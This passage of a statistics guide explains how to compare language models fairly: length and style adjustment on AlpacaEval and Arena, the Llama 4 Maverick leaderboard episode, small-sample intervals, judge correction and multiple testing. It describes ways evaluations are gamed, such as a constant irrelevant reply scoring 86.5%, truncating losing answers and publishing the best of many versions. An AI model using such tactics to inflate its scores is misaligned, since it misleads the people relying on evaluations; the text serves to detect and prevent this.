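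In log odds, the scale the regression uses, the raw lead is ln(0.643/0.357) ≈ 0.59 and the adjusted lead is ln(0.516/0.484) ≈ 0.06. Length therefore accounts for about nine-tenths of the lead, though this split is approximate because the method adjusts each prompt separately. The adjusted win rate is 1.6 points above 50%, which is about the size of the sampling error. When the team told the same model to be concise, its raw win rate fell to 22.9%, and the adjustment raised it to 41.9%.

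The adjustment also changes comparisons between different models. All the win rates in this table are against GPT-4 Turbo, whose answers averaged 2,049 characters.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snorkel-Mistral, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% |
| PairRM-Yi-34B | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% |
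| Samba-CoE, best of 16 answers | 1,578 | 27.0% | 31.5% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% |

The Bradley–Terry calculation for a common opponent gives Snorkel-Mistral an implied win rate against Claude 3 Opus of 57% from the raw figures and 39% from the adjusted ones. If the adjustment is right, Snorkel-Mistral's lead was false. Opus's implied win rate against PairRM-Yi-34B is 47% before the adjustment and 63% after it. A developer who looked only at the raw figures might have announced that these two models were about equal, when the adjusted figures put Opus well ahead.

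### Limits of the length adjustment

Samba-CoE and Qwen1.5-72B had nearly the same average length and raw win rate, but adjusting for length raised Qwen's win rate by 10.1 points and Samba's by only 4.5. The regression fits a separate length coefficient, φ, for each model, so a model gains more if its shorter answers lose more often. Those answers may lose because the judge favors length, or because the model writes less on questions it can't answer correctly. The second reason is a matter of quality, but the regression doesn't separate it from the first.

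A developer could exploit this by cutting short the answers that would have lost anyway. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the adjustment raised it to 25.9%. They therefore added a penalty on large values of φ, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

The adjusted score also shifts with ordinary changes in response length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length limits given to one small model, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

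As evidence that the length adjustment helps, Dubois and colleagues report that it raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement has a p-value of 0.07, so it may be partly due to chance. Arena's ranking is also an imperfect standard for judging the adjustment, because Arena's voters may have the same length bias.

Controlling for length doesn't prevent other ways of influencing a judge. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. Anyone who read a few answers would have noticed, so testers should always read some, even when a model does all the judging.

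A developer comparing only two models can fit a simpler regression, with a constant and the length term. The constant gives model A's log odds of winning when both answers are the same length. This requires some pairs with answers of similar length. If A's answers are always twice as long as B's, the estimate for equal length is an extrapolation.

Another option is to average A's win rate on prompts where its answer is longer with its win rate on prompts where it is shorter. This is easy to explain but imprecise when one group is small. With 900 prompts in one group and 100 in the other, the standard error is about 2.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the raw win rate.

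### Style control on Arena

Arena applies the same idea to human votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The β values are the models' strengths. The z values compare the two answers' length in tokens and their numbers of headings, bold passages and lists, and the γ values measure how much each feature affects the vote. For each feature,

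z = (A's count − B's count)/(A's count + B's count)

after which LMSYS rescales the values so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headings and bold type were between 0.019 and 0.031. If the unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good one has odds of winning of e^0.249 ≈ 1.28, a win rate of 56%. That is equivalent to 43 points on Arena's rating scale, more than the 34 points between the first and fifteenth models in November 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so most of the apparent effect of lists was due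 to length.

Arena's style adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Unlike length-controlled AlpacaEval, Arena estimates one set of style effects for all models, so truncating a single model's worst answers has less influence on the correction. But the method assumes that voters reward length equally for every model and every kind of prompt.

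Chen and colleagues later extended the regression to cover emoji and the emotional tone of the answers. Such corrections cover only the features that someone thought to measure. Arena acknowledged that a positive tone might accompany better answers, in which case the correction would also remove some of the real difference in quality.

### Controlling style before the vote

A tester who runs a new comparison can reduce differences in style before the judges see the answers, instead of estimating their effect afterwards.

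Matched-length prompting gives both models the same target length, such as "answer in 150 to 200 words". *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* recommends stating a length because many prompts don't say how long the answer should be. The tester should check the actual lengths and decide beforehand what happens to answers outside the range. The result then applies to answers of about that length. A model that excels at long explanations may do poorly under a tight limit, so testing two or three lengths is worthwhile if users need answers of different lengths.

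Rewriting both answers into one style controls for formatting and tone. A program can strip out bold type, headings and emoji without changing a word. Changing the tone or length requires a person or another language model, either of which may correct an error, omit a useful detail or add a mistake. The rewriter should not come from the developer of either model being compared, and should not be told which model wrote which answer. Someone also has to check a sample of the rewritten answers against the originals, because if the rewriter repaired more of one model's errors than the other's, the comparison would favour that model.

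Scoring correctness separately avoids some of these problems. Expert checkers or an answer key determine whether each answer is right, while other judges say which answer they prefer. The tester can then report each model's accuracy and the win rate among pairs in which both answers are correct. Suppose A is right on 80% of prompts and B on 70%, but judges prefer B in 55% of comparisons. The win rate alone would hide A's advantage in accuracy. Reporting accuracy as well shows that B's answers are more popular but less often right. This method suits factual questions and code better than condolence letters, which have no correct answer to check.

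### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised the model's performance-to-cost ratio and cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena (now Arena) for an "experimental chat version". This version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version was a different model. Interconnects' *Llama 4*, a commentary from the time, noted that many people had seen Llama 4 behave very differently on LMArena than elsewhere.

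In a statement of 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the released version and said it was updating its rules. According to The Decoder (2025), the tested version consistently wrote longer, more formatted answers with frequent emoticons in the published comparisons.

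Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version was in 32nd place by 11 April. Dwarkesh Patel later put it at 35th when he interviewed Meta's chief executive for *Mark Zuckerberg*. Zuckerberg replied that it had been "relatively easy" for the team to tune a version of Maverick that could reach the top. He said that the released version had no such tuning, and that optimising too much for tests like LMArena had led Meta astray in its own products.

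Meta's announcement did call the version experimental, and Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions. But a reader choosing a model to download would naturally have assumed that the 1417 score was for that model.

A win rate from 2,000 independent votes has a 95% interval of about 2 percentage points either way. More votes would have measured voters' preference for the experimental version more precisely, but would not have shown how good the released version was or whether the experimental version's answers were more accurate. The two ranks do not show how much of the drop was due to style, because the tuning may have changed the content too. Adjusting for length and formatting could have removed part of the advantage, but not the part due to emoji or warmth.

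Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A developer who wants a score published before a model's release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. Developers may still test several unreleased versions in private, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised.

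### Style as part of quality

Users may reasonably care about style. A numbered list helps someone follow a recipe, and a person who asks for advice after a bereavement may need a warm answer. A longer answer may also contain more information. GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers, which lost almost all of their lead in the adjustment, might have included facts that some users wanted. LMSYS notes that a worked explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

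Suppose that A adds a 50-word safety warning to every medical answer, B never does, and judges prefer A's answers because of the warning. Because the warning always comes with extra words, a regression on length may attribute A's whole lead to length and put its adjusted win rate at 50%. The adjustment would then remove a difference that patients should care about. The tester can find out why judges prefer A by replacing the warning with empty phrases of the same length. If A's lead disappears, judges value the warning, and if it stays the same, they like length.

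Judges' preference for longer answers does not show that those answers are more useful. According to AlpacaEval's website, it is unclear whether the extra length helps people in practice. A judge may spend a minute reading one answer, while someone using the model at work may have to read hundreds of long ones.

Remeli and Hardt give a different reason not to worry too much about style. They had language models compare answers to five sets of questions with known answers, then checked the resulting rankings against the ranked models' accuracy. On four of the five sets, only 6% to 9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. Correcting for length, formatting and self-preference improved the rankings only slightly. Even on SimpleQA, 80% of pairs were in the right order, although the judge itself scored only 4.9% on its factual questions.

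These results are good evidence that style need not ruin a ranking of models with clearly different abilities, but weaker evidence that it doesn't distort claims of parity. Remeli and Hardt asked the judge to pick the answer it was more confident was correct, not the one it preferred. They excluded models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, though they report that this had little effect on the correlations. They also did not test models tuned to win comparisons, as Maverick was. They acknowledge that bias may affect absolute scores more than rankings, and a parity claim depends on the absolute win rate. A bias of 6 points that left most rankings unchanged could still turn a 56–44 difference into a tie.

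*Style Outweighs Substance* reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared model judges' preferences with results on a large collection of standardised tests and found that the preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment (whether models behave as intended). Differences in what the judges were asked may explain much of the disagreement, since judges have more reason to look past style when asked to find the correct answer than when asked for a general preference.

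### Choosing which result to report

The right figure depends on the claim.

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| Users of this product prefer A's answers | The raw win rate, with judges who resemble the users, and each model's average answer length |
| A's answers are better apart from length and formatting | The adjusted win rate, the raw one beside it, and the features in the adjustment |
| A is right more often | Accuracy, scored separately |
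| A and B are equal in general | Both win rates, each with its interval inside the equivalence margin |

In the GPT-4 Turbo example, the raw win rate of 64.3% rules out equality within 5 points. If the adjusted rate of 51.6% has a similar standard error, its 90% interval runs from about 49% to 54%, which would support equality within that margin at equal length. A developer could report only the figure that supports its preferred conclusion. To prevent this, the tester should choose the style features and the main result before seeing any votes.

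Whether to adjust also depends on the task. In August 2025, LMArena announced in its *Leaderboard Changelog* that style affected votes on web-search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It therefore made the unadjusted ranking the default for search while it studied the difference. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. A developer with a single comparison can report both results in one sentence: "The judge preferred the detailed answers 64% of the time, or an estimated 52% at equal length."

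## Analysing the results

Suppose a developer has collected votes on 80 prompts. Models A and B answered every prompt, and three crowdworkers, chosen at random from a large pool, judged each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote which. They could declare a tie. Before the test, the developer fixed the number of votes, decided to count ties as half a win, and set a margin of 5 points. The votes below are fictional, but real ones can be analysed the same way.

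### From 240 verdicts to one interval

| Verdicts on a prompt | Number of prompts | A's score on each |
|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 22 | 1 |
| A, A, tie | 8 | 5/6 |
| A, A, B | 12 | 2/3 |
| A, tie, B | 6 | 1/2 |
| Three ties | 4 | 1/2 |
| A, B, B | 10 | 1/3 |
| Tie, B, B | 6 | 1/6 |
| B, B, B | 12 | 0 |

The judges preferred A 122 times and B 86 times, and declared 32 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is (122 + 16)/240, or 57.5%.

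A developer who treats these as 240 independent votes gets a standard error of 3.0 points and a 95% interval of 51.7% to 63.3%, so A appears to be significantly ahead (p = 0.01). But people who read the same two answers tend to agree. All three judges chose the same model on 34 prompts, whereas independent verdicts would have produced only about 14 such prompts. The analysis should therefore treat the prompt as the unit:

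1. Average the three verdicts on each prompt, which gives the scores in the table.
2. Average the 80 scores. The result is again 57.5%.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the 80 scores, which is 0.360, and divide it by √80. The standard error is 4.0 points.
4. Add and subtract 1.99 standard errors. This multiplier comes from the t distribution, which allows for the fact that the standard deviation is itself an estimate. The interval is 49.5% to 65.5%.

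The p-value rises to 0.07, and A's lead is no longer significant. The 240 verdicts carry about as much information as 130 independent ones.

The same result can be expressed as a paired difference, which is A's score minus B's on each prompt, averaged over the 80 prompts. Per hundred comparisons, judges preferred A 15 more times than they preferred B, with an interval from −1 to 31. A test with an answer key can be analysed the same way, using marks instead of votes.

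Dropping the ties gives 122/208, or 58.7%. Here the number of untied verdicts also varies from prompt to prompt, so the standard error needs a different formula. If prompt i has w_i wins for A among m_i untied verdicts, and r is the overall win rate of 0.587,

standard error = √((80/79) × Σ(w_i − r × m_i)²) / Σm_i ≈ 4.6 points

The interval is 49.4% to 67.9%, which leads to the same conclusion. If the two ways of treating ties had led to different conclusions, the developer would have to keep the result from the method chosen beforehand as the main one and report the other beside it.

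The 95% interval includes 50%, so the developer cannot claim that A is better. It also cannot claim parity, because the 90% interval used in an equivalence test runs from 50.8% to 64.2%, past the 55% limit. But both intervals are entirely above 45%, so the developer may claim non-inferiority: "On 80 prompts, judges preferred A's answers 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half (95% interval 49.5% to 65.5%). A is not worse than B by more than 5 points. The test does not establish whether A is better."

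### Intervals for small samples

The usual confidence interval relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, and estimates the standard error from the sample. Both steps become unreliable when there are few prompts, especially if one model wins nearly all of them. If model A wins 20 of 20 comparisons, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%.

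The bootstrap does not solve this problem. It draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and uses the spread of their averages as the interval. If the original sample contains no losses, the new samples cannot contain any either.

| Method | 95% interval for 19 wins in 20 | 95% interval for 20 wins in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 85% to 105% | 100% to 100% |
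| Bootstrap | 85% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |
| Bayesian, all win rates equally likely beforehand | 76% to 99% | 84% to 100% |

The Wilson interval contains every true win rate that a significance test would not reject, and it uses the standard error that each of those rates would imply:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Bayesian interval comes from a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of wins plus one and the number of losses plus one.

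Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in much smaller tests. The 92.5% figure is an average that includes many very high and very low accuracies, where the usual method performs worst. For two equal models and 80 untied votes, the usual interval contains the true win rate of 50% about 94% of the time, so the shortfall is much smaller for near-even counts than for lopsided ones.

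Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many more methods on samples of 15 to 100 items and built the recommended ones into evalstats, a free Python package. In simulations of paired right-or-wrong results, which included deliberately lopsided cases, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference 63% of the time with 15 items and 89% with 100. In samples from real benchmark results, the figures were 83% and 95.5%. The advice against the bootstrap therefore matters most below about 50 items.

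| Type of score | Interval for one model | Interval for a paired difference |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price |
| Continuous, between fixed limits | Logit-t | Logit-t |
| Ratings, such as 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Normal-inverse-gamma |

The logit-t method calculates a t interval on the log-odds scale and converts it back, so the limits can't fall outside the possible range. The normal-inverse-gamma method is Bayesian and starts from weak assumptions about the average and the spread.

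The Bonett–Price method adds two imaginary items, one won by each model. To apply it to the 80 prompts, the developer can take the majority verdict on each. A wins 42 prompts, B wins 28, and 10 are tied. The adjusted difference is 43/82 − 29/82, or 17 percentage points, with an interval from −3 to 37. This interval is wider than the one from the average scores, partly because a majority verdict treats a 2–1 vote like a unanimous one.

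Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for paired results instead. In Arawjo's simulations, the Bayesian and Bonett–Price intervals performed almost equally well on average, but in the worst case Bonett–Price contained the true difference 91.7% of the time and the Bayesian method 89.0%. The plain t interval from the worked example also did well, with 94.9% coverage for continuous scores.

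The evalstats package prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo chose this minimum partly because false positives are hardest to control with so few items without losing power. Even 15 items may be too few to detect a real difference. With 15 untied votes, a test has 80% power only if the better model's true win rate is about 86% or higher.

### Correcting a model judge with human votes

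Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines cheap verdicts from a model with a smaller number of human ones. The model judges every pair, people judge a random subset, and the average disagreement on that subset corrects the model's total. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, give the estimate in this form, where j is the model's verdict on a pair (1 for A, 0 for B) and h is the human one:

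corrected win rate = average of j on the N pairs without human votes + average of (h − j) on the n pairs with both

variance = Var(j)/N + Var(h − j)/n

Suppose a model judge prefers A in 58% of 2,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, drawn at random from the same source, both the model and a person give a verdict:

| | Model prefers A | Model prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Person prefers A | 91 | 13 |
| Person prefers B | 27 | 69 |

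The model chose A 118 times and the people chose A 104 times, so the model overstates A's win rate by 14/200, or 7 points. The corrected win rate is 58% − 7%, or 51%.

The plain formula gives the model's verdicts full weight even when they are noisy. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human average and adds only a fraction λ of the information from the model:

corrected win rate = h̄ + λ × (average j on the N pairs − average j on the n pairs)

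The fraction that minimises the variance is Cov(h, j)/((1 + n/N) × Var(j)), here 0.56.

| Method | A's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge alone | 58.0% | 1.1 points | 55.8% to 60.2% |
| People alone | 52.0% | 3.5 points | 45.1% to 58.9% |
| PPI | 51.0% | 3.3 points | 44.5% to 57.5% |
| PPI++ | 51.4% | 2.9 points | 45.8% to 57.1% |

Using the model judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is for the judge's preferences rather than people's. With PPI++, 200 human votes give about as much precision as 300 would without it. The correction is valid only if the human-judged pairs are a random sample. Choosing pairs that look interesting, or only those on which several models disagree, gives the wrong correction.

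### How many human votes the correction saves

The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between human and model verdicts. No matter how many pairs the model judges, n human votes can give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) human votes used alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that when verdicts are yes-or-no, no other unbiased method that uses only the verdicts can do better. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test, so the correction can at most double the effective number of human votes.

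The second result may not apply to a head-to-head comparison, because its proof takes "no more accurate" to mean that the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested model wins. A judge with 80% agreement doesn't meet that condition if the model wins 50% of the time. The first limit still applies. If the models are equal and the judge errs equally in both directions, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one, and agreement has to exceed 85% before the correction more than doubles the value of a human vote. In Dorner and colleagues' data, GPT-4 as a judge of MT-Bench answers never reached a factor of two. Factors above two appeared mainly when strong models judged a much weaker one.

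Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turned the variance into a planning formula. If a study with human votes alone would need n* of them, and a model judges N pairs in total, the number of human votes needed is

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

In Kim's example, a study that would need 200 human ratings needs only 65 if the model rates 2,000 items and ρ², the squared correlation between human and model ratings, is 0.7. Crowdworkers and model judges seldom agree that well. Detecting a 55% win rate with 80% power takes 785 untied human votes. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, ρ² is about 0.36, and adding 10,000 model votes reduces the number of human votes needed from 785 to 517. Unlimited model votes would reduce it only to 502.

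Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, a level at which each human vote was worth about one and a half votes in simulations, and advises dropping the model judge below 0.2. There should be at least 30 human labels for each model, and none of them should come from the data used to write or tune the judge's instructions. If the judge is reliable on some topics and unreliable on others, it helps to collect more human votes on the topics where it is unreliable. The saving is modest, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined.

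### High agreement does not prevent false positives

Many researchers check a model judge against a few human ratings, report high agreement, and then run significance tests on the model's verdicts alone. Arawjo simulated this practice with biased judges. For ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and returned to the intended 5% only above 0.99. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the false-positive rate, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

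The likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one model becomes statistically significant. With a noisier judge, the same bias would reach significance less often. The exact rates depend on the biases built into the simulation, and a judge that favoured neither model would not produce them.

The same problem occurs with real essays. Six language models graded 860 essays by students learning English, on four topics that trained human raters had scored almost equally (p = 0.47). The models' average grades agreed with the human ones at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers usually call "substantial". Yet a test on those grades found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), largely because the models overrated essays on one of them. Correcting the model grades with 30 human-graded essays per topic raised the p-value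 to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction 300 times, choosing those essays at random each time. The corrected grades still gave a false finding in 3.7% of the repeats, the same rate as the human grades alone. Adding the model grades therefore made 30 human grades about as precise as 47, but did not reduce the rate of false findings.

Judge bias can also hide a real difference. In another of Arawjo's examples, with simulated scores, a change to a writing assistant improved its feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter. The judge favoured long answers, and its scores showed a difference of −0.08 (interval −1.15 to 0.98). A developer who trusted the judge because its agreement with human scores was 0.83 would have concluded that the change made no difference. The corrected analysis needed human scores for only 15 items per version to find an improvement of 1.43 points (interval 0.53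 to 2.32).

An agreement rate also does not indicate which model the judge's errors favour. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can raise one model's score by 10 points and lower another's by 10, which is enough to hide or reverse a true difference of up to 20 points.

### One correction for two models

When a tester scores two models separately, a correction based on the judge's errors on one model is safe to apply to both only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' answers. Testers may want to reuse the correction because human labels are expensive.

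The usual correction here, the Rogan–Gladen formula, uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects).

corrected accuracy = (share accepted + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose model A is right on 73% of questions and B on 70%. The judge accepts 90% of right answers from both. It rejects 80% of A's wrong answers but only 50% of B's, which are more persuasive. It therefore accepts 71.1% of A's answers and 78% of B's. Now suppose the tester measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A's answers and uses them to correct both scores. A's corrected accuracy is 73%, which is right, but B's is (0.78 − 0.20)/0.70, or 83%. A is truly 3 points ahead, but the corrected scores put it 10 points behind, compared with 7 points behind in the uncorrected scores.

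Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When both models shared one correction, the estimates from two judges put Gemma 33.0 and 21.8 points behind, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The judges were particularly bad at recognising Gemma's wrong answers. The formula's denominator was close to zero for Gemma (0.09 and 0.18), and a small denominator magnifies any mismatch between the models.

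Using PPI++ to correct each model with its own labels rightly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and most of the intervals excluded the true value. On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost exactly equal, the shared correction again put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 and 5.7 points. The judges' measured quality did not differ significantly between the models on these questions, so passing that check does not make a shared correction safe when models are close.

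In a head-to-head comparison, the equivalent mistake is to reuse a correction from another pair of models. The 7-point correction in the earlier example applies only to A against B, so the tester needs new human votes to compare A with C.

### Many comparisons

If a tester runs ten independent tests at the 5% level and the models are equal in all of them, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Eight models make 28 pairs, so a tester who compares every pair on helpfulness, accuracy and tone has 84 results to choose from.

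The Šidák correction gives each of k tests a stricter threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/k), which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at or below 5%. For 28 pairs, the threshold is 0.0018, and each interval extends 3.12 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power then takes twice as many votes per pair, because (3.12 + 0.84)² is twice (1.96 + 0.84)².

Arawjo recommends the Šidák correction for intervals. For p-values, the Romano–Wolf method loses less power because it uses resampling to account for the overlap between comparisons that share prompts. When there are fewer than 30 items, the method is unsuitable, and it can fail when right-or-wrong results are very lopsided. In either case, Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, which corrects the ordinary p-values in order of size.

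A demonstration with real data shows how much statistical power the correction takes away. A small model sorted 120 support tickets under eight instructions, and Arawjo repeatedly drew 20 of the tickets to simulate a small test. Picking the instruction with the highest score was wrong 43% of the time. With bootstrap intervals, at least one of the 28 intervals missed the true difference in about 90% of draws, even after the Šidák correction. With Bonett–Price intervals, this happened in 0.6% of draws, but 20 tickets were almost never enough to rule out even the worst instruction. With 80 tickets, the same analysis ruled it out 97% of the time.

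A developer who claims parity on all five measures tested doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because all five equivalence tests have to pass and a false claim requires at least one of them to err. A developer who runs five tests and claims parity on whichever measure passes does need a correction, because the chance of a false claim is as high as 23% if the tests are independent and each uses a 5% significance level.

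Choices within a single analysis can have the same effect. In the worked example, A's lead has a p-value of 0.07. Switching to a one-sided test after seeing the votes would reduce it to 0.03, and counting all 240 verdicts as independent would reduce it to 0.01. Each choice might look reasonable in a report that did not mention the others.

### Stopping when the result pleases

A tester who checks the count repeatedly and stops at the first significant result gets many chances at a false positive. With ten equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, two equally good models will show a significant difference about 19% of the time. A threshold of about 1% at each check brings the overall risk back to 5%, as long as the tester fixes the number of checks in advance.

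A developer who wants a tie can also make one more likely by choosing when to stop. Suppose model A's true win rate is 55%. A test of exactly 50 untied votes will end 25–25 about 9% of the time. If the developer keeps collecting votes after the fiftieth and stops as soon as the two models have equal votes, the chance of eventually getting an exact tie is about 48%. Readers couldn't distinguish the published result from any other even split, so a report should state how the tester decided when to stop. Stopping once the interval is narrow enough does little harm, because near 50% its width hardly depends on which model is ahead.

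### The best of several versions

Before a release, developers usually have several versions of a model that differ slightly in training. If they test all of them and publish only the highest score, the score will be too high even if the versions are equally good.

The highest of ten independent, normally distributed results with the same true value is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above that value. With 100 untied votes per version, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so if ten versions all have a true win rate of 50%, the best score will average about 57.7%. About one time in six, at least one of the ten will beat its rival by a statistically significant margin.

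| Versions tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain with 100 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points | 1.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11.2 points | 2.1 points |

If all the versions answer the same prompts, their errors are correlated and the gain is smaller. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain by about 30%.

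Real versions do differ, so the top scorer's lead is partly real. Suppose the versions' true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points and each test has a standard error of 5. The highest-scoring of ten versions will appear to be 8.3 points above average, but only 1.1 points of that lead are real. Testing the chosen version again on new votes and publishing only the second result corrects this.

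### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues argued that this kind of selection had distorted Arena's rankings. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4. They also saw ten private versions from Google between January and March 2025, and none from universities. They disclose that some of them work for Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena.

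To measure the effect of testing many versions of a model, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but they gave inconsistent figures of about 100 rating points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another.

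Arena's operators, then called LMArena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two identical copies had overlapping intervals, as one would expect of equal models. They also objected that the simulated gain depended on how widely the simulated scores varied, which Singh and colleagues had chosen. In LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points.

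A rough calculation supports the operators on how much a developer can gain by luck. In a near-even comparison with 3,000 votes, one standard error is about 6 rating points, and the best of 50 equal versions gains 2.25 standard errors, or 14 points. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require versions that differ in quality. But even a gain of 11 points is larger than the 7-point gap between first and second place in November 2026. The overlapping intervals do not refute the criticism either, because a developer who submits the same model twice and publishes the higher score gains from chance even though neither score is surprising.

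*Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical note, adds that one purpose of a benchmark is to help a developer find its best version. That is reasonable for someone choosing a model to use, but less reasonable for comparing developers if one has tried 27 versions and another only one. The version that wins on Arena may also be the one best adapted to Arena's voters, as with Llama 4. LMArena replied that any developer may submit as many versions as capacity allows, and that the policy had been public since March 2024.

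The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues found that models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, compared with 3.3% for models from Reka, a small developer. This gave the larger companies more user prompts to learn from. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the site for users. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of prompts taken from Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it does not measure the gain in Arena's human votes.

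Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish the score of every version tested, with no right to withdraw it, and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised neither, but it agreed to mark retired models. Singh and colleagues had counted 205 of the 243 public models that had almost stopped appearing in comparisons without notice to their developers, while the official list of retired models had only 47. LMArena also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

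New votes reduce the gain from luck but do not remove it if the votes from before release stay in the total. With 3,000 votes before release and 2,000 after, three-fifths of the original gain would remain. A developer with exactly ten versions would avoid the label, although the highest-scoring of ten equally good versions gains about two-thirds as much from luck as the highest-scoring of 50.

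## Comparing the safety of two models

Before releasing a new language model, a developer usually compares its safety with that of a model already in use. The comparison may cover harmful answers, deception, or unauthorised actions by agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The developer usually claims that the new model is no less safe than the old one, which is a claim of non-inferiority. It seldom needs to show that the new model is safer, but it has to state how large an increase in failures it would tolerate and then rule out a larger one.

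Comparing the safety of two models takes more data than comparing preferences, because failures are rare. If each model fails in 1% of trials, the other 99% provide almost no information about which is safer.

### Which mistake costs more

A test with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power has a 5% chance of a false alarm when two models are equally safe, and a 20% chance of missing a difference of the size it was designed to detect. A false alarm means extra testing or a later release for the developer, while a missed difference can expose millions of people to a more dangerous model.

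A non-inferiority test with the same settings reverses the two risks. A model that is worse by the full margin has at most a 5% chance of passing, and an equally safe model has a 20% chance of failing. Developers can lower the 5% chance to 1% by running about 60% more trials.

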